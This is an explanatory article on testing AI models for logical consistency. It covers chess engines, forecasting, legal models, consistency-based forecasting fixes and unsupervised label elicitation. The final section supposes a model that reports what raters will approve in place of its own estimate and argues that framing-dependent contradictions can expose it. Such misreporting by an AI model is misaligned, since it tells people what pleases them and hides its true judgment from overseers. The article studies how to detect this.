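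The researchers replied with an outside estimate that rated a 2021 version of Leela at roughly 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000. No human has reached 2,900. People who work on Leela had also told them that newer versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. After a private exchange, the objector agreed that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with several hundred nodes, though probably not with one.

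That settles whether the engine was superhuman at 400 nodes. The experiment with different amounts of search also included a one-node setting. There, playing the recommended move shifted the rating by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions, but this is weak evidence about superhuman play. The objector's example still shows that a few more seconds of search can remove a particular contradiction. The experiments found contradictions in a superhuman engine moving very fast, and they don't show how many would remain at tournament settings.

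### Searching for contradictions

Random sampling finds serious errors slowly when an engine makes so few, so Fluri and colleagues also used a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and keeps those whose ratings change most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between pairs of survivors, makes small random changes, and repeats for up to 20 generations before starting again with new boards. The algorithm needs only the engine's ratings, not access to its inner workings.

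The researchers ran this search three times against Leela at 1,600 nodes, examining 50,000 boards each time. Differences above 0.5 appeared on 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% of the boards (100 to 250 boards), compared with 0.05% (about 25) in a random sample of the same size. Differences above 0.05 were less common than in the random sample, at 9% of boards instead of 15%, because the search concentrated on the kinds of board that produced large differences.

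A low violation rate in a random sample therefore doesn't mean that serious contradictions are hard to find by searching for them. A directed search tests whether a model can fail badly, but estimating how often it fails in ordinary use requires a random sample.

### Forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4

The forecasting experiments used early 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so the results are now a historical baseline. Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 questions in 1,220 variants, covering negation, paraphrase, monotonicity over time and Bayes' rule. They asked both models to reason before answering and took the median of three runs. The table gives the share of question sets with a violation score above 0.2, and the average score in brackets.

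| Rule | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% (0.34) | 10.9% (0.10) |
| Paraphrase, four wordings | 104 | 30.8% (0.21) | 12.5% (0.13) |
| Monotonicity, five dates | 50 | 42.0% (0.23) | 16.0% (0.11) |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% (0.28) | 58.8% (0.25) |

GPT-4 failed well under half as often as GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three rules but did little better on Bayes' rule. It failed on 30 of the 51 question sets for Bayes' rule (58.8%), and GPT-3.5-turbo failed on 35, a difference too small to show any improvement. When the researchers repeated the test with more randomness in the models' answers, GPT-4 did worse, failing on 38 sets compared with 33 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

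The high failure rates on Bayes' rule are partly an effect of the scoring. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. For negation, the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 1 by 0.2 to reach it. The table therefore exaggerates how much harder Bayes' rule is than negation, a problem that the arbitrage metric of 2024 was designed to remove. The comparison between the two models on Bayes' rule is unaffected, because the same threshold applied to both.

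The control with repeated questions showed that randomness explains only a small part of the paraphrase failures. Fluri and colleagues also examined the range of GPT-4's answers for each year over six runs, using a sample of the monotonicity questions. For at least one question, no series of values within those ranges moved in only one direction.

### Human-rights cases and bail

The first legal experiment used a small language model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The model was right in about 82% of cases. Fluri and colleagues took 500 cases, each a list of facts, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword one fact at a time. They checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. When they picked the fact at random, the legal model rarely changed its decision, and only when its original estimate was close to 50%.

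The researchers then used the model's internal calculations to find the fact it gave the most weight, and reworded that fact. This time the decision flipped in 50% of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, and in 7% of those where it had predicted one. As in chess, targeted tests exposed frequent contradictions in a model that had looked consistent under random testing. Outside testers of commercial models usually cannot see the internal calculations used to target these tests.

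In the second experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether suspects should get bail, based on the records of 1,560 real suspects and ten variants of each record, five more serious and five less serious. For 78 suspects, or 5%, at least one variant moved the decision in the wrong direction, for example from refusing bail to granting it when the record was more serious.

Most of these changes were fairly mild, since the model could also answer "undecided" and only 10 of the 78 were reversals between yes and no. The share of individual comparisons that went wrong was also lower than 5%, because each suspect had ten chances to produce a contradiction. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did better here than in forecasting because each case consisted of only a few facts, so it could apply a simple and mostly consistent rule, although such a rule can still be a bad way to decide who goes to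 jail.

### Simple probability rules in 2026

Current reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, have almost stopped breaking the simplest probability rules. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on sets of probabilities that had to add up to 1. The median error was no more than 0.02 for any model, though medians could hide a few large errors. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) also mentions an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

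The result is similar for the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule in English, while Mistral Large broke it 10% of the time. The test had only 50 items, so it could easily have missed a failure rate of a few per cent.

Models that answer without reasoning first are less consistent. Li and colleagues switched off reasoning in Qwen3.8-27B, a medium-sized open model, and gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. When the model wrote down its probabilities, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.12 on average, about the same as GPT-4's error on forecasting questions in 2023.

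The measured consistency also depends heavily on how the examiner obtains the probability. When Li and colleagues instead used the probability that the same model's next word would be "yes", the average miss rose to 0.29, and the model rejected both the label and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

They also tested Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026 to make decisions by returning probabilities instead of text. Its answers missed by 0.064, about five times what random variation in its answers would produce. But two wordings of the same negated statement differed by about 0.06 on average, so sensitivity to wording may explain part of Jev's apparent trouble with negation.

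### Negation and paraphrase in words

Models are much less reliable when they have to apply "not" to an ordinary question. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which must have a different answer. On questions they first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

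In the six open models that Yoon and colleagues examined, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. They traced the calculations inside four of these models and found that "not" weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a default alternative, such as Paris for questions about capitals. If the model's support for Madrid is strong enough, it still answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Such questions are odd, though, and a model might reasonably take this one for a typing error.

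Ambiguity is a bigger problem in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Hasan, Greff and Grissom asked 29 models whether conclusions containing words like "probably" followed from short statements. They switched off the models' reasoning where possible. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 78% of questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that". Its accuracy fell to 21% when the same questions began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%.

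In ordinary English, someone who agrees that he will probably come would often answer yes to "Is it not correct that he will probably come?" Opus answered yes to 10% of the questions in the first form and 66% in the second, which fits that reading. Because of this ambiguity, which Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, the drop of nearly 60 points is weak evidence of illogical reasoning.

A clearer comparison is between "Is it true that" questions, on which the 29 models together scored 71%, and "Is it false that" questions, on which they scored 58%. Many models also tended to answer yes, or to answer no, regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where yes was correct and questions where no was correct, and took the lower figure. Only nine models did better than a coin toss on this measure. Opus 4.7 scored 57% and Sonnet 4.6 scored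 64%.

In the largest of these recent paraphrase tests, *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put reworded questions about facts and mathematics to 13 older models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. They turned off random sampling so that only the wording would vary. Rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than about five percentage points, but in the worst case 47% of the question sets received conflicting results, such as a correct answer to one wording and an incorrect answer to another.

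A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss most of this instability, because the answers that became wrong and those that became right largely cancelled out. Some of the conflicts may be false alarms, caused by rewordings that changed the question's meaning. People who checked about 1,250 of the rewordings agreed that 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing as the original. The remaining few per cent are far too few to explain the worst results.

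### Rules that combine several answers

Potash also tested the expected-evidence rule, or law of total probability, when the model had to infer an unstated fact. In one example, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees each source's past reports, already checked for accuracy. It must estimate the chance that the plant will close, the chance that a certain newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if that newspaper is careful and if it is careless.

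In this example, the correct chance that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it isn't, so the overall chance of closing must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the average gap over all 90 items and over the hardest group. Items in that group described the evidence only in words such as "usually" and asked about claims with several linked parts. The table also shows how much reasoning each model did, counted in *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

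| Model | Average gap | Hardest items | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 1,100 |

The two best models had an average gap of less than two percentage points. Haiku's gap on the hardest items was as large as the difference between 50% and 69%. The gaps came almost entirely from items that required judgment or several linked steps. When the task was a plain calculation with every number given, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055.

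Potash asked some of the questions in three slightly different wordings to see which gaps would persist. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. The gaps for Gemini, Haiku and DeepSeek largely persisted, so asking again would not remove them. GPT-6.1 Sol also had a small persistent gap. These estimates are rough because they come from only 57 items.

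More capable models don't do better on every rule. *OptimismBench* also includes a "dose-response" test, which checks whether a model's probabilities move in the expected direction as the amount of something changes. Opus 4.6 got the direction wrong in 29% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 33%, although neither had broken the rule about two events. The smaller Haiku 4.5 was also wrong in 29%. These expectations usually rest on facts about the world as well as logic, so a few of the reversals may be defensible.

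### Whether reasoning has closed the gap

Reasoning models are now nearly consistent on simple sums of probabilities. On rules that combine several uncertain judgments, only the best models are close to consistent. It is less clear how much of the progress is due to reasoning itself. Potash tested models that reasoned, while Li and colleagues switched reasoning off, but they used different models and questions, and neither compared one model's consistency with and without reasoning.

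More reasoning did not bring more consistency in Potash's data. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, and DeepSeek used about 40 times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol but had nearly twice the average gap. Models from different companies differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question put to the same model. Answers were no more consistent with the wording that drew out more reasoning, though the differences in reasoning length may have been too small to show a benefit. In chess, by contrast, Leela's consistency rose steadily with search.

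Richardson and colleagues examined the probabilities that open models give to statements and found exceptions to the general improvement. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones on a particular rule, even where they did better on other measures. They also did poorly on negation. Capability seems to reduce contradictions overall, but a developer can't assume that a new model improves on every rule.

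### Rare failures in capable models

As failures become rarer, random testing needs far more questions to find them. At 3,200 nodes, playing Leela's recommended move changed its rating of the position by more than 0.25 in about 3 out of 10,000 positions. A tester would need about 10,000 random positions for a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure, since 0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.05. That is easy in chess, where databases hold millions of positions, but it would be very laborious with forecasting questions, because someone has to make sure that the questions in each set are logically related in the right way.

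Small, deliberate changes to a question can reveal failures much faster. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of Jev on a well-known puzzle from psychology. Jev had to say whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Many people wrongly choose the second. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original puzzle and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version with the same logic, with an average confidence of about 95%. Repeating the original puzzle would not have revealed this mistake, but the 1,000 runs cover only one puzzle, so they don't show how often Jev makes it.

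The newer language-model studies mostly used fixed or randomly generated questions without searching for those a model would handle worst, so a directed search would probably find more and larger contradictions. None of them repeats the 2023 tests on Bayes' rule questions, yearly forecasts of sporting records or bail cases with a current frontier model. The closest thing to a paraphrase test of such a model is Potash's set of three wordings, which differ only in phrases like "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that".

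## Whether more consistent answers are more accurate

For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set is certain to score better, but the more consistent of two models is not necessarily more accurate. To test whether more consistent forecasters are usually more accurate, Paleka and colleagues assembled questions with known outcomes in 2024 and compared forecasters on both measures.

### Forecasting questions with known outcomes

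Some of the questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events. The researchers collected over 500 that closed between May and mid-August 2024 and kept the 242 that passed a check for clarity. Language models wrote the rest from news articles published that July and August. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to a question based on one is usually yes, and a model changed some of the details to balance the answers. For example, a question about Tesla upgrading the software in 1.5 million vehicles in China became one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access looked up the outcomes and got fewer than 5% wrong in the researchers' tests. The researchers used 1,000 of the news questions to measure accuracy.

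GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then combined the questions into sets for ten consistency rules. Random combinations can produce absurd questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 if Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. A language model therefore rated 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant their questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets in total, with a separate query for each question. The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, which answered only 50 sets per rule because it was so expensive.

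The study tested two versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Several models answered both with and without written reasoning, making 15 forecasters in total. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

Even o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, often gave inconsistent answers. It broke the negation rule on 58% of question sets from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news, the paraphrase rule on 56% and 53%, and the conditional probability rule on 41% and 66%. Its violation rates were lowest for the consequence rule (27% and 18%) and the "and" rule (24% and 23%), both of which allow a range of answers. Many violations were large. The average arbitrage score for negation was 0.07 to 0.08, not far below the 0.095 that results from giving an event a 70% probability and its negation 60%.

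### How closely consistency tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation in which less consistent forecasters were less accurate, 0 would mean no linear relation, and a negative value would mean that more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The table gives the results for both metrics.

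| Rule | Forecasting sites, arbitrage | Forecasting sites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| "A or B" from A and "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
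| "And" and "or" together | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| All rules | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Consistency on the two conditional rules correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, while consistency on the negation rule correlated positively with accuracy on one set and negatively on the other. One plausible reason is that a forecaster can pass the negation check by staying close to 50%, which doesn't work for conditional probability. The choice of rule can also change which model looks more consistent. On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini broke the negation rule less often than o1-mini (43% against 52%) but the conditional rule more often (88% against 66%).

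The plots show only 14 forecasters for the forecasting sites and 12 for the news questions. The correlation of 0.62 on the forecasting sites has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The correlation of 0.49 on the news questions has an interval of −0.12 to 0.83, so the combined arbitrage score may have no relation to accuracy there. The intervals for the conditional rule, 0.76 to 0.98 on the forecasting sites and 0.23 to 0.91 on the news questions, stay above zero. All these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the forecasters as unrelated when three of them use GPT-4o. The conditional rule was also the best of ten on the forecasting sites, and the best of ten usually looks better than it is, though its good result on the news questions makes luck a less likely explanation.

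The researchers excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. They did this to avoid biasing the result toward their hypothesis, since models that are bad at everything would strengthen the correlation. But the cut could also remove a forecaster that is consistent and badly wrong, which is the case an examiner most needs to know about. An examiner without ground truth couldn't make the same cut, because calculating a Brier score requires knowing the outcomes.

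The simplest explanation for the correlation is that better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of it. They also compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for news, slightly below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency on the arbitrage metric. With so few forecasters, those differences mean little. The correlations for the frequentist metric (0.85 and 0.66) and the conditional rule were more clearly above those for MMLU.

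Consistency checks are still useful for measuring general ability without an answer key. But comparing models can't show whether a particular model's contradictory answers are less accurate than its other answers, which is what someone relying on that model wants to know. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing this by building many related questions around each forecast and comparing the forecast's consistency with its eventual error, but they do not report the comparison. There is also some evidence against a general link. A 2023 study by Harsh Raj and others, which Paleka and colleagues cite, found little or no correlation between giving consistent answers to paraphrased questions and giving correct ones on TruthfulQA. That test is built around common misconceptions, and a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it however the question is worded.

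### A benchmark that resolves in 2028

Results on short-range questions may also be a poor guide to results on long-range ones, where consistency checks would be most useful. The same study therefore includes a benchmark of 900 questions that resolve in 2028. One is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years running, and another is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The researchers used these questions to make 300 sets for each of the ten rules, or 3,000 in all.

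The only forecaster tested on these questions was GPT-4o with written reasoning. It broke the conditional rule on 66% of question sets, the negation rule on 49%, the paraphrase rule on 37% and the consequence rule on 7%. Anyone can score these forecasts once the questions resolve, but results from one forecaster can't show whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate. Testing that would require forecasts from many models, all made without knowledge of the outcomes.

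An ordinary benchmark loses its value if its answers leak into a model's training data. Here no answers exist yet, so accidental exposure to the questions does much less harm. A developer could still train a model to be consistent on these questions, and Paleka and colleagues suggest that a future version of the benchmark should keep some of them secret.

Easy checks may also stop separating good forecasters from bad ones. *Prophet Arena*, a forecasting benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), includes two checks on the probabilities a model gives to the outcomes of a single event. The first requires, for example, that bitcoin be no likelier to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. The second requires the probabilities to add up to 1 when exactly one outcome can occur. Most of the models did very well on both. If nearly every model passes a check, the result can't help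 predict which models will be more accurate, and an examiner needs harder checks.

### Raising consistency on purpose

A correlation across models does not show whether making one model more consistent would also make it more accurate. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested a prompt designed to make a model's answers to a question and its negation consistent. Those answers became more consistent, but the model's answers to paraphrases became slightly less so. The prompt seems to have helped the model satisfy one rule without making its predictions more coherent overall.

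Paleka and colleagues tried a more systematic method called *ArbitrageForecaster*. It reuses the bettor's new prices from the arbitrage metric, which form a consistent set of forecasts. To answer a question, the program writes a related one, asks the underlying model both, calculates the new prices, and reports the price for the original question. If the related question only rewords the original, this is equivalent to averaging the log-odds of the two answers.

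The program's answers can still be inconsistent, because it writes new related questions every time. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. The program combines the first two and answers about 55% to the original question. When asked the paraphrase, it combines the second and third and answers about 65%, so the gap is still 10 points. Applying the program to its own output brings in more wordings and moves neighbouring answers closer together. The researchers proved that if the program always writes the same related questions, and repeated rounds settle on fixed probabilities other than 0 and 1, the violations shrink to zero.

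Covering all ten rules takes 49 queries per question, and each further round multiplies that by 49. Even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, the researchers estimated a cost of 2 cents per question for one round and $2,500 for four, so they tested only a few rules. The table shows average arbitrage scores on the news questions after four rounds. For expected evidence, the program instead made four successive adjustments, each with a new related question.

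| Rule used for the adjustment | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

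Adjusting the forecasts for negation removed almost 90% of the negation violations but made the forecasts worse overall, which a check on negation alone would have missed. Violations of the conditional rule more than doubled, the average violation over all ten rules rose by half, and the Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.185 to 0.201.

The theorem about incoherent forecasts concerns the total error over the question and its negation, while the Brier score here counts only the original question, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. The first round of adjustment had already raised the Brier score to 0.204. If the program had taken a plain average of the original answer and the one implied by the negated question, the implied answers would have needed a Brier score of at least 0.22 to raise it that much. The actual averaging is slightly different, but GPT-4o-mini was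 probably still worse at forecasting the negated questions, so the adjustment pulled its better answers towards its worse ones. That would fit the earlier finding that models often overlook the word "not".

The paraphrase and expected-evidence versions did better. Expected evidence cut the average violation over all ten rules by more than 40% and lowered the Brier score to 0.173. But Paleka and colleagues conclude that their method does not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on rules it doesn't use, which is fair given that two of the four versions made accuracy worse. They had expected the expected-evidence version to help because it takes another possible event into account. But it also combines several answers from the same model, and averaging several answers often improves forecasts even when no rule is enforced. An experiment that used the same number of queries for plain averaging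 would help separate the two effects.

All these adjustments change the probabilities without considering the reasons for them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues that this wastes a language model's main advantage, which is that it can also give the evidence behind each forecast. Suppose a model gives a party a 30% chance of winning both houses of Congress but only a 25% chance of winning the House. Moving both figures to 27% would hide the contradiction. The two answers may rest on different evidence, perhaps because the model found a recent poll while researching one question and missed it on the other. Finding the contradiction could then improve accuracy, because the model could in principle reconsider both questions with all the evidence and reach a single view that is better informed than either answer.

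### Searching for labels that fit together

The best evidence that coherence can lead to correct answers comes from *internal coherence maximization*, a method for training models without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with a *pretrained* model, which has been trained only to predict text, and a few thousand unlabelled statements, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. The method searches for the set of true and false labels that fit together best, and the researchers then train the model on those labels.

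Each set of labels gets the score

U = αP − I

Here *I* counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as true. *P* measures *mutual predictability*, which is how confidently the model predicts each label after seeing all the others. The number α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires exactly one statement in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible ways to label them. A model given that "honesty is more harmless" is true can predict that "correct code is more harmless" is also true, because both follow from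 the same idea of harmlessness. Labeling honesty and cheating as the more harmless options would be just as logical but much harder to predict.

Trying every combination is impossible with thousands of statements, so the program searches step by step. It begins with about eight statements labelled at random. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. The program keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, mostly early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. Starting with eight labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately, because the program can revise earlier labels.

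The table compares the results with those of an older method, contrast-consistent search, which looks inside the model for a signal that behaves consistently when a statement is negated. The last column shows the same models' results with external labels.

| Task | Older method, consistency only | Internal coherence maximization | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
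| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

The new method nearly matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowd workers' judgments. The older one did far worse. It also can't identify which of two opposite sets of answers is right, because swapping every "true" and "false" leaves the answers exactly as consistent as before. Wen and colleagues counted whichever version scored higher, which favored the older method. The two methods differ in other ways too, since one reads the model's internal activity and the other retrains the model, so the gap in the table isn't due to mutual predictability alone.

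The researchers attribute most of the method's success to mutual predictability. Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On the helpfulness task the rules were essential, because without them the search nearly always ended by giving every statement the same label. The rules mainly prevented that useless solution, and the rest of the method's success came from the model's existing knowledge.

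In another experiment, the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached about 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct answers. Consistency here only required never attributing both posts in a pair to a man. Five human annotators were perfectly consistent, but they were right on only 60% of the test examples.

Internal coherence maximization also depends on what the pretrained model has already learned. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether the method could identify the preferred poems. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the quality of a poem with the sun. The search finds whatever idea makes the labels easiest for the model to predict, which turned out to be close to truth on TruthfulQA but could be something else on another task, such as what most people believe.

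In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used their method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, the assistant scored the same as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. These scores were ratings from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than a direct measure of accuracy. When the researchers tested the reward models directly, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. They found this unsurprising because their method can only draw out abilities the model already has, while good labels can add information.

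All of these tasks had answers to check against. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that success on standard benchmarks probably overstates how well these methods would work in real uses, which may involve difficulties that the benchmarks lack. For example, if a method were used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, nobody could measure its accuracy, so it might fail undetected until the consequences were catastrophic. The paper recommends testing these methods on datasets built to include the difficulties expected in important applications.

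### When agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have long debated the similar question of whether beliefs are more likely to be true if they fit together. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out that several unreliable witnesses can be convincing if they independently tell the same story, because they would be very unlikely to agree if it were false.

Suppose ten people are equally likely to have committed a theft. Each witness names the thief 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the chance that Smith did it is 30%. If a second witness independently names Smith, the chance rises to 62%, and a third raises it to 86%. In general, each new report multiplies the odds by h/f, where h is the chance that a witness makes the report if it is true and f is the chance that a witness makes it if it is false. Here h/f is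 0.3 divided by about 0.078, or nearly 4.

This reasoning works only if each witness is at least somewhat reliable. If they pick names at random, h equals f, and the chance that Smith did it stays at 10% however many of them agree. The witnesses must also be independent, meaning that if we already knew the truth, hearing one witness's report wouldn't help us predict another's. If the second witness just repeats what the first said, the chance stays at 30%. The philosopher Erik Olsson argued in 2005 that coherence supports truth only under conditions like these, so it cannot justify a set of beliefs by itself.

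Even when both conditions hold, the more coherent of two stories is not always the likelier one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no ranking of stories by coherence alone can guarantee that the higher-ranked story is likelier, and Olsson proved a similar result. This is because which story is likelier can depend on how reliable the sources are. Consider two stories of three reports each, both with a 5% chance of being entirely true before any source has reported. The table shows the chances that some of the reports are false.

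| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Story B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Which story is more likely after independent sources have reported all three of its claims depends on how reliable the sources are. If they are ten times as likely to make a report when it is true as when it is false, story B is more likely than story A (65% compared with 61%). If they are only 1.25 times as likely, story A is more likely (7.9% compared with 7.3%). A measure of coherence based only on how the claims fit together can't pick the more likely story in both cases.

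A language model's answers meet the reliability condition on many subjects, but they are not independent, because they all come from the same network trained on the same data. Asking the questions in separate conversations prevents the model from copying one answer into the next, but it doesn't remove mistakes learned in training. If the model has read a false claim in a thousand articles, it will probably repeat the claim however the question is worded.

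A paraphrase check can reveal little about mistakes that a model repeats across wordings. We can split the model's error on each wording into a part shared by both wordings and a part specific to that one. The shared part cancels when we subtract one answer from the other, so the difference contains only the specific parts. Averaging the answers leaves the shared part unchanged. If two answers differ by 10 percentage points, the squared error of their average is always 0.0025 lower than the mean of their squared errors. GPT-4o-mini's Brier score was 0.185, so gaps of that size account for little of its error.

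Answers to different questions can be closer to independent than answers to two wordings of the same question. The conditional check compares three estimates, and if a model reaches them in partly different ways, they are less likely to agree by accident. This may be another reason the conditional rule tracked accuracy best in 2024. Internal coherence maximization goes further and combines judgments on thousands of different statements, so mistakes peculiar to a few matter less. Neither method can remove an error that affects all of a model's answers in the same direction. Feedback training could introduce such an error if the raters share a mistaken belief.

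## Why a model that predicts approval might contradict itself

If raters share a mistaken belief and apply it the same way every time, a model trained on their approval can repeat the mistake without ever contradicting itself. But people's verdicts also change with the *framing* of a question, which is the way someone puts it as distinct from what it asks. The argument that this could expose an approval predictor has four premises:

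1. When raters cannot judge an answer, their verdict on it depends partly on the framing of the question.
2. An approval predictor gives the answer it expects raters to endorse for the question as worded.
3. The examiner asks the related questions in separate conversations, so the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another.
4. A goodness-tracker derives all its answers from one estimate, so framing makes no difference to them.

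If all four are true, conflicting answers across framings point to approval prediction.

### A fifty-year forecast

Suppose a model has to judge a new dam design, and its raters know little about engineering. They would accept 0.7 as an answer to "Will this design stay safe for fifty years?" and 0.6 as an answer to "Will it fail within fifty years?", where failing means not staying safe. The table shows how the two policies would answer, using invented numbers.

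| Question | Approval predictor | Goodness-tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Will this design stay safe for fifty years? | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Will it fail within fifty years? | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Sum | 1.30 | 1.00 |

Both models may have computed a 62% chance that the design stays safe, but only the goodness-tracker outputs that number. The approval predictor's answers imply a 70% chance in one conversation and 40% in the other, which is a large violation on the arbitrage metric. Still, we can't recover the model's own estimate from the contradiction, since averaging the two answers gives 55%, not 62%.

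The check catches the approval predictor only because these raters are inconsistent. If they had accepted 0.7 and 0.3, the predictor would have passed while still misreporting its estimate by eight percentage points.

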